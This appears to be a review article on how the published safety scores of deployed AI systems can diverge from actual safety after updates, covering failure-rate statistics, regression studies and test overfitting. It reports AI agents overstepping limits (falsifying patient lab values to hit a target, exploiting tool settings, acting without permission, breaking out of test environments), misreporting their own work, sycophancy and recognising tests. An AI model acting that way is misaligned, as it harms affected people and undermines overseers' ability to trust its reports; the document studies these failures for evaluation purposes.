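# Detecting hidden declines in the reported safety of deployed AI systems after repeated updates

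## Reported safety and actual safety

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually publish safety results when they release one, such as how often the system helped with a request for a weapon or gave a harmful answer to a user who hinted at suicide. After release, they continue to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, replace filters and move traffic between machines, but they publish new safety results for only some of these changes. Over a series of updates, the published figures can hold steady or improve while the product people use becomes less safe. Makers of medical software and self-driving cars also revise products already in use and face the same problem. Most of the evidence on AI concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

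### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system consists of one or more models and everything else a user's request passes through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The developer can change any part of the system after release.

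| Part | What it does | A typical later change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Numbers, learned in training, that turn a request into an answer | Further training, or storage at lower precision to save cost |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words | A reworded rule |
| Safety classifiers | Smaller models that screen requests and answers | A new threshold for blocking |
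| Routing | Rules that decide which model handles a request | More traffic to a cheaper model |
| Tools and retrieval | Web search, code execution, documents the model can consult | A new tool |
| Serving software | The programs and machines that run the rest | A new build, sometimes with a bug |

Changes outside a model's weights can greatly affect its safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests, reports an example. OpenAI placed several models in simulated offices, with email, browsers and sales software, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, produced bad outcomes in 18.8% of cases. Adding a written policy on when to stop and ask the user reduced this to 8.0%, with no change to the weights. The policy made much less difference for Astra (3.4% against 3.0%), so an effect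 measured on one model can't be assumed to be the same size on another.

Bugs in serving software can change a product's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. In August 2025, users complained of poor answers from Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs. The first complaints had been hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback.

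A product name is a poor guide to whether a model's reported safety still matches its actual safety. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. An alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) followed deepseek-chat, an alias from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A silent update, by contrast, is one that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose.

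### How a safety score comes about

A safety score needs a version of the system, a set of test items, a grader and, usually, several attempts at each item. OpenAI's choices for Astra illustrate each of these.

The main test items were conversations modelled on difficult examples from real traffic, chosen around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. A grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, checked each response and action against OpenAI's policies. The safe completion rate was the share that passed. OpenAI tested the model without its system-level safeguards to see how it behaves on its own. The company warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

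This is a reasonable and common way to stress-test a model, but it leaves out much of what the table above lists. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluation as testing models on isolated prompts, with little regard to who is asking or through what product. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating whole systems, gives an example that testing either model alone would miss: a router predicts well on average which model users will prefer, but sends the most dangerous requests to the cheaper model.

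Repeated attempts are necessary because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The same item can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday with nothing changed. If version v fails item i with probability pᵢ(v), and the test has m items, the rate that the test is trying to establish is

R(v) = [p₁(v) + p₂(v) + … + pₘ(v)] / m.

R(v) is the reported failure rate of version v of a system on a particular test with a particular grader. Evaluators estimate it by running each of the test's m items n times and dividing the number of failures by m × n.

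The actual failure rate, A(v), is the share of real uses in which the deployed system fails. Suppose real use divides into kinds, such as homework, medical questions and requests for illegal goods. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of all use, and the whole system fails on it with probability qₖ(v), then

A(v) = w₁q₁(v) + w₂q₂(v) + …

R gives every test item equal weight and often concerns the bare model, whereas A weights each kind of request by how often people make it and concerns the whole deployed system. Nobody can observe A directly, so a developer can only estimate it by sampling real conversations and having a grader judge them. The grader's mistakes then become part of the estimate.

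### What counts as hidden degradation

Take a version v and a later version w. Hidden degradation has occurred between them if

A(w) > A(v) while R(w) ≤ R(v),

with both values of A taken over the same mix of real uses. An invented series of five versions shows what this looks like.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure rate, R | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
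| Actual failure rate, A | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

At a million uses a day, failures have risen from 20,000 to 30,000 a day, but a developer who saw only the upper row would report in good faith that they had halved.

Real figures for both reported and actual safety are scarce, since only the developer holds the records of real use. The best so far come from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured failures in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 and compared them with the published scores on difficult prompts. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, test failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while failures in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 assistant turns. On extremism, the test showed no failures for any of the four models, but the rate in use went from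 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, then to 0.8 and 4.6.

Nine categories over three changes of model give 27 comparisons, and the test matched the direction of change in actual use in 16 of them. In five, the rate of unsafe output rose in actual use but not in the test, though one of these rises (violence, from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000) is too small to mean anything. In another five, the test showed a decline in safety where safety in actual use had improved. The difficult prompts were therefore a weak guide to actual safety, with errors in both directions rather than always making the models look safer.

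These cases don't prove hidden degradation in the strict sense either. The mix of conversations changed between models, OpenAI adjusted system prompts, and for the typical category the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the earlier deployment through GPT-5.2, they also got a forecast of less sexual content. The rise may therefore have come from new kinds of request, or from some part of the live system that the replay did not reproduce. The data do show that a score and a rate in use can move substantially in opposite directions at a company that measures both.

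### What does not count

A regression is a loss of safe behaviour from one version to a later one. It is not hidden if the developer reports it. For example, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model scored worse than its predecessor on hateful requests that combine text and images, and added that the difference was not statistically significant.

A loss of general ability is also different from a loss of safety. In 2026 Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, got worse after several changes, one of them to its system prompt. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's internal tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Users got poorer code, which is not in itself unsafe, though in a medical product it would be harder to separate a loss of ability from a loss of safety. Tests this narrow could also have missed a drop in safety of the same size.

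Hidden degradation can occur without deliberate misreporting, because a developer may believe every figure it publishes. This seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released after favourable test results and soon withdrew because the model flattered users. Reported figures can also be wrong by mistake. Williams and colleagues found that they had copied a rate in their own forecast as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method, and corrected it.

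Changes in who uses the system are harder to place. Suppose that a system fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 21% of risky ones, and that no update touches it. If risky requests make up 5% of use, the actual failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. If their share grows to 10%, it is 3%. People now meet half as many failures again, and the published score gives no sign of it, yet the system behaves exactly as before. This is why the definition holds the mix of uses fixed. The change in the actual rate splits into two parts:

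A(w) on new uses − A(v) on old uses = [A(w) − A(v), both on new uses] + [A(v) on new uses − A(v) on old uses].

Only the first bracket measures degradation. In the example it is zero, and the whole rise comes from the second. The developer should still act on the rise, since the additional harm is real and a stricter filter might well be the answer, but undoing the last update would not help. The two parts are harder to separate when an update itself attracts new uses, as one that makes the model more capable tends to. The new mix then seems the better common basis, because it reflects the requests people are actually making.

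A failure rate also ignores severity, since it counts a rude remark and a working recipe for poison as one failure each. If minor failures fall from 2% to 1% of uses while grave ones rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, the total drops by almost half, so by that measure there is no hidden degradation. But if a grave failure is a hundred times as bad as a minor one, the expected harm has doubled. Applying the definition of hidden degradation to each class of failure separately avoids this problem. In this example, grave failures have become five times as common, and the degradation is hidden if the published results for that class show no rise.

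In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, meaning the one whose conduct best matched what Anthropic intends. It still put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than earlier ones and worked with less supervision, so a rare lapse could do more damage. Anthropic disclosed the higher risk, so this is not a hidden decline, but it shows why a single average cannot measure safety as a whole.

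### How much of a change is chance

Some changes in a score are due only to chance in which items and answers are sampled. A confidence interval measures this chance variation. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The standard formula for a 95% interval around a share p̂ observed in N independent trials is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to 300 cases in 2,000, or 15%, and gets an interval of 13.4% to 16.6%.

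Safety tests often produce rates close to zero, where this formula breaks down. With no failures in 15 trials it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 15 trials had settled the matter. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that even at 100 items such intervals, nominally 95%, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found Wilson and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval the best performers on pass/fail data. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

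[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N).

If a system has no failures on 15 test items, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate extends to about 20.4%, the figure that *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports. A perfect score on so few items is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of one in five.

Suppose each version in the invented series was tested once on each of 1,000 items. Version 1 failed 20, so the interval for its failure rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Version 5 failed 10, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, a standard calculation gives an interval for the difference from just below zero to about 2.1 percentage points, so the halving could be due to chance.

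Very rare failures require far larger samples. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 for extremism under GPT-5.4. To bring the upper end of a Wilson interval down to that rate, an evaluator would have to check about 83,500 randomly drawn uses and find no failures.

Running each of a hundred items ten times gives 1,000 answers. These give a precise estimate of how the model behaves on those items, but a much less precise one for other items of the same kind, because there are still only a hundred items. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals for the fixed set of items and distinguishes them from intervals for the wider population that the items might represent. A published interval is hard to use unless the developer says which kind it is.

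Neither kind covers the distance between R and A. However narrow the interval around a reported rate, the actual rate can lie elsewhere or move the other way, for any of these reasons:

- fixes fitted to the test items
- averages that conceal losses in one category, language or group of users
- small declines that add up over many versions
- a changed test or a changed grader
- a model that recognises the test
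- a published result for a different version from the one in use

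## How often and why updates make systems less safe

Researchers check whether a new version is less safe than the previous one by running both on the same test items with the same grader. Several groups have done this for language models since 2023. In two recent studies, results got worse in almost half of the comparisons, though many of those changes were small enough to be due to chance. Most of the comparisons are between major releases, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, so they don't show how often the smaller updates in between make results worse.

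### Twelve generations of open models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of open-weight chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave all twelve models the same 200 items from each of five tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias and stereotyping, ToxiGen has the model judge whether a text is toxic, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses the right requests. Each item was given in three wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

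Test scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, counting rises and falls alike. To judge how much of this could be chance, the team pooled the results of each line's three generations on each test, assumed that all three had the same underlying rate of correct answers, and simulated the scores 5,000 times. The simulated changes averaged 2.2 points, and only about one simulation in a thousand averaged above 3.3. The team treats this as a rough yardstick rather than a formal test because the simulation ignores that all the models answered the same items. The observed average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the team left out any one test or line.

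Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines. That proportion means little on its own, because chance would also make about half of the changes declines. The size of the declines is better evidence. Six were smaller than the 2.2 points that chance would produce on average, but others were far larger. For example, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations. On both tests that the team classes as safety tests, Yi improved at every step, while Qwen declined at every step, from 71.3% to 61.7% on ToxiGen and from 74.2% to 63.7% on XSTest.

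All twelve models are small by commercial standards, with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the team ran them in compressed form. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and simple rules supplied the correct answers for ToxiGen and XSTest. The team also kept only totals, so nobody can check which items a model line began to fail. Fan and colleagues therefore conclude only that a score belongs to the version tested and that nobody should assume it holds for the next one.

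### Agents under pressure to meet a target

A model can also do harm through its actions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They built 40 simulated workplaces where an agent has rules to follow and a target that gives it an incentive to break them. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file have laboratory results within the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 results as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with values within the limit.

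Each model went through every scenario twice, once with instructions that demanded the target outright and once with instructions that only mentioned that it mattered. Four models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. For nine product families, the team ran a predecessor from 2025 through the same scenarios. To get an interval for each difference, they drew 40 scenarios at random with replacement, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times.

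| Family | Versions | Violations, older | Violations, newer | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
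| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly distinguishable from chance. If nothing had changed in any family, nine such independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. Grok's rise is unlikely to be a false alarm because its interval is so far from zero.

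The average severity score fell in seven of the nine families, so it would be wrong to conclude that newer agents are generally worse. In GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, the fall was larger than chance would explain. For Kimi and the small Qwen model, the violation rate rose slightly while average severity fell slightly, so whether they became more or less safe depends on the measure.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 also served as graders, though not of their own runs. Counting their verdicts on their own runs would have cleared three runs for each model, too few to remove either rise. The more important limits are that the scenarios are invented, nobody checked the graders' verdicts by hand, and the team ran each version of a scenario once per model, at a setting that suppresses random variation. The percentages therefore show how models compare under pressure, and Li and colleagues warn against reading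 them as rates of misconduct in real use.

### The security of generated code

Programming assistants show a more favourable trend. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family. They collected 100 attempts at every task, or 380,800 programs. Each program went through one test of whether it worked and another that attacked it with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. If F is the share of programs that work and S the share that both work and survive the attack, then

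G = F − S

is the share that work but are insecure. These are the dangerous ones, because a programmer who checks only that the code runs will accept them.

S rose in every family between the first release and the newest, but G shrank much less evenly. For OpenAI's larger models, G fell from 0.30 to 0.13. For Google's, it barely changed, because S rose by about as much as F, which went from 0.69 to 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced working but insecure code in 28% of attempts, though the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%. Whether Google's models became safer depends on whether one counts insecure programs per attempt or per working program.

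Some updates can make models less secure even when security is improving in general. Santos de Moura and colleagues also measured the share of tasks for which fifty attempts produced a working program but no secure one. This share rose in the middle release of three families, by 7.4 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. All three recovered in the next release, so comparing only the oldest and newest models would have missed the decline. Among OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that caused the most trouble overall.

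Some of the findings on single weaknesses rest on one or two tasks. The tasks are also older than most of the models, so some models may have seen them in training. This could exaggerate the improvements but would not explain the declines.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of code. Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks and found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. Elgedawy and colleagues tested nine complete products in three rounds between 2023 and 2025. By the last round, every product could produce working code for every task after being asked for revisions, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently. Testing products is closer to what users experience, but it can't separate changes in the model from changes in the software around it.

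These studies show that regressions happen, but they can't show whether any were hidden because they lack the developers' published results and records of real use.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In the best-known early comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave seven kinds of task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using one version of each model from March 2023 and another from that June. They found both improvements and declines, according to a summary by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed what such results mean, arguing that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability.

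Suppose a test asks whether each of 500 numbers is prime, and all of them are. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100%, and a model that always answers "no" gets 0%, although neither can identify primes. An update that changed a model's answer from always "yes" to always "no" would look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

This objection also applies to some safety tests. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, one of the three wordings asked for reasoning before the answer, and the scoring program took the last letter in the text as the model's choice. The models could write only 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, so a newer model that reasons at greater length could run out of space before answering and lose the point. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect a change in style.

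The objection has less force when a test observes harmful conduct directly, because it makes no difference to the patients in the clinical trial that the agent still has the ability to behave well. When Li and colleagues asked the models afterwards to judge their own runs, Grok 4.20 judged 46 of its 49 violations unethical, and GPT-5.5 judged 14 of its 17 unethical. The models committed these violations even though they could recognise them as wrong.

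In another early study, Liu and colleagues compared the robustness of different versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, meaning how well the models handle inputs altered to make them fail. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Liu's team found that updates did not consistently improve robustness and that larger models were not necessarily more robust.

### Changes that help singly and harm together

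Developers usually combine many changes into one update, and changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. OpenAI gives this explanation for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model. The company first trained the model on good examples. The model then wrote answers to prompts, reward signals rated them, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The signals assessed, for example, whether an answer was correct, safe and popular with users. Engineers tested many small adjustments to this process separately, then merged them into one candidate and evaluated it for release.

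The candidate changes for the April update concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

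A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and that training adds up the signals:

total reward = main signal + new signal 1 + new signal 2.

The main signal scores the candid answer 0.6 higher than the flattering one, while each of the two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.35 higher. If either new signal is added alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.25. If both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. An engineer who tested the new signals one at a time would miss this shift.

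The cause was less clear in OpenAI's case, because only one of the changes the company names was a reward signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one by one. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI evaluated the merged model, so merging the changes doesn't explain why the release went ahead. The automated test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and with answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

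Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and their checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A good result showed that the training had worked as intended, but not whether pleasing users was good for them.

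The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently, and it admitted that it had described the changes in too little detail in its release notes.

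OpenAI gives no figure for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the actual failure rate rose. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and publish known limitations with later updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

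### Further training on harmless data

Training can weaken refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. The same weights produce every kind of answer, so training that improves one kind can damage another. Let L(new) be the model's error on the new examples and L(refuse) its error on requests that it should refuse. The gradient of an error, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest. A small training step moves the weights by −η∇L(new), where η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, the error on refusals then changes by

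−η ∇L(refuse) · ∇L(new).

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the error on refusals rises. Training on examples in which the model helpfully answers every question could have this effect, because it makes the model more likely to answer in general. Developers can counteract this by adding examples of correct refusals, but this protects only the kinds of refusal those examples represent.

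Santos de Moura and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can weaken a model's safety more in some categories than in others, even when the data are harmless. They also report that safety training in Liu and colleagues' study made models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) but less robust when classifying text.

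Their own results include a possible example of harm from specialised training. Qwen 3 Coder, a version built for programming, was clearly the least secure of the three large Qwen models on six of 16 weakness types, and the next general-purpose version recovered on all six. But Qwen 3 Coder was also about twice as large as its predecessor and, unlike the other two, did not reason before answering. Any of these differences could have caused the decline. Specialisation doesn't always have this effect, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, also built for programming, produced fewer working but insecure programs per attempt than the first release in its line.

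### Compression and cheaper models

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits to save money. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding changes most weights slightly. These rounding errors can change how likely the model is to refuse a request.

Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d measures the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, and compression lowers d by 0.5. On a borderline request with d = 2, failures rise from 11.9% to 18.2%. On a clear-cut request with d = 6, they rise from 0.25% to 0.41%. The second increase is tiny in absolute terms, but it makes failures about 65% more common. A test with 1,000 clear-cut requests would find two or three failures before compression and about four after it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Rounding can also raise d and make the model refuse more often.

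This calculation shows how harm could arise, but not how often it does. Fan and colleagues compressed all twelve of their models to four bits, so their results can't separate the effect of compression from that of a new generation. For most of their open models, Santos de Moura and colleagues used compressed versions supplied by the developers. They justified this with earlier findings that such versions do about as well as the originals on tests of whether code works. Such tests may be a poor measure of safety, since code can work and still be insecure.

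Sending requests to a smaller model also saves money, and there is more direct evidence that it can make systems less safe. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between smaller and larger models from five families. Thirteen showed no significant difference in the share of programs that worked but were insecure. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model was worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its share of working but insecure programs was 5.9 percentage points higher. A provider that moved programming requests from Pro to Flash and tested only whether the code worked would see almost no change.

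The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a smaller share of such programs than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect of changing models has to be measured for each pair of models. Faults in serving software, such as those that affected Claude in 2025, are another cause.

### New abilities that bring new failures

Some regressions happen because a model has become more capable. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek became more likely to write programs that an attacker can overload. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs and found a common cause. For a task that involved searching a text, earlier models wrote code that looked for the user's search term exactly as typed. The newer models wrote code that treated the term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This is more flexible, but an attacker can supply a pattern and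 a text that together take an extremely long time to match.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In ten of 80 runs the smaller model behaved safely and the larger one did not, while the reverse happened in four. The larger model investigated its surroundings more thoroughly, reading its tools' source code and finding settings it could exploit to reach the target, whereas the smaller one tended to run the tools as they were and accept the result. In the Qwen family, the larger model was the safer one far more often, so greater ability does not always make a model less safe.

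OpenAI found a regression of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, and decided in September 2026 not to release it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. It also described its own actions less reliably than its predecessor did.

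Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Training an agent to persist when it meets obstacles makes it more useful, but can also teach it to ignore obstacles that are there for a reason. This would explain why the two changes appeared together, though OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release. The company planned to investigate and to keep the same underlying model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

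The main difference from April 2025 is that OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that got worse and acted on the results. It also had strong reasons to look for this kind of failure, because during the preceding summer its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The press accounts give no failure rates for either version, so it is impossible to say how large a decline was enough to stop the release.

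OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Some of the problems remained. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model called Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and in response it changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

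## Fixes fitted to the test

When a developer finds a regression, it usually makes a patch, a change intended to correct a known failure. It may train the model on better answers to the prompts that failed, add a rule to the system prompt or adjust a filter, and then test the system again. If it reuses the test that revealed the failures, a good result is weak evidence that the regression is fixed, because the patch may have corrected those items and little else. Statisticians call it overfitting when a system does better on the data that shaped it than on new data of the same kind.

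### How the reported rate falls while the actual rate rises

Suppose that a system fails on 10% of the items in a developer's test and on 10% of fresh items, meaning new items of the same kind that nobody has used to develop or select the system. Fresh items stand in here for real use. Each update adds 3 percentage points to both rates. The developer then patches the failures it can see, which removes 80% of failures on the test but only 20% of failures on fresh items:

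new R = 0.2 × (old R + 3)

new A = 0.8 × (old A + 3)

| Updates so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure rate, R | 10% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.75% |
| Actual failure rate, A | 10% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 12% |

Every patch in this example makes the system better than it would be without the patch. The developer's records show failures falling by more than 90%, yet users encounter more failures than at the start.

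If each update adds u points to the failure rate and each patch removes a share c of the failures, the rate settles at u(1 − c)/c. With u = 3, the actual rate stays at or below 10% only if patches remove at least 23% of failures on fresh items. If they removed 30%, the rate would fall to 7%. Whether the system gets safer therefore depends on how well patches work beyond the test, which the test can't measure.

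Some of the apparent improvement can occur without any fix. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 30% of the time. One run produces about 300 failures. If the developer turns those 300 prompts into a test and runs the unchanged model on them, it will fail on about 90, an apparent reduction of 70% that is due to chance alone. Rerunning the old version alongside the patched one shows how much of the improvement arises this way.

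A test built from the old version's failures also concentrates on that version's weaknesses, so a new version with just as many weaknesses elsewhere will look safer. A rerun doesn't correct this bias. The bias may be one reason why OpenAI's difficult prompts, which it chose from an older version's failures, were a weak guide to failures in actual use.

### The theory of reusing a test

A developer can overfit to a test without training on any of its items, by choosing the candidate with the best score. Suppose 20 candidate patches all leave a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on the same 500 items. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will show a failure rate of about 7.5% on average, through luck alone.

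A larger test solves this if the developer chooses all the versions in advance, and the number of items needed grows slowly with the number of versions. For k versions and n items drawn at random, the chance that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). Keeping every error within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 items for one version and about 10,400 for a hundred.

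This bound no longer holds once the results for one version influence the next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers and see a score. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. After k submissions on n items, the combined answers can beat chance by on the order of √(k/n), although the entrant knows nothing about the subject. In a simulation, the combined entry scored well above chance on the 4,000 items used by the ordinary leaderboard, but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

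Their remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. It compares each entry's error rate with the best rate released so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. Because an error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times, entrants learn little however often they submit. With a suitable margin, the released figure is very likely to stay within an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true rate of the best entry so far, whatever strategy the entrant uses. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real entries to a competition on the website Kaggle. The ranking barely changed because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

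The Ladder suits a contest better than a safety record because it tracks the best version so far. When a later version is worse, the released figure does not change, so a developer that published it as its current safety score would conceal every regression.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method that can also report bad news. Developers have full access to one set of items, but can reach a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. They might ask how often a new version fails. Thresholdout calculates the average on both sets and then does one of two things:

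- If the averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the average from the open set. The developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget, B.

Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out. Until then, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value, provided that the holdout is large enough and that fewer than B of the open set's estimates have been off by more than τ/2. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the budget must grow more slowly than the square of that size.

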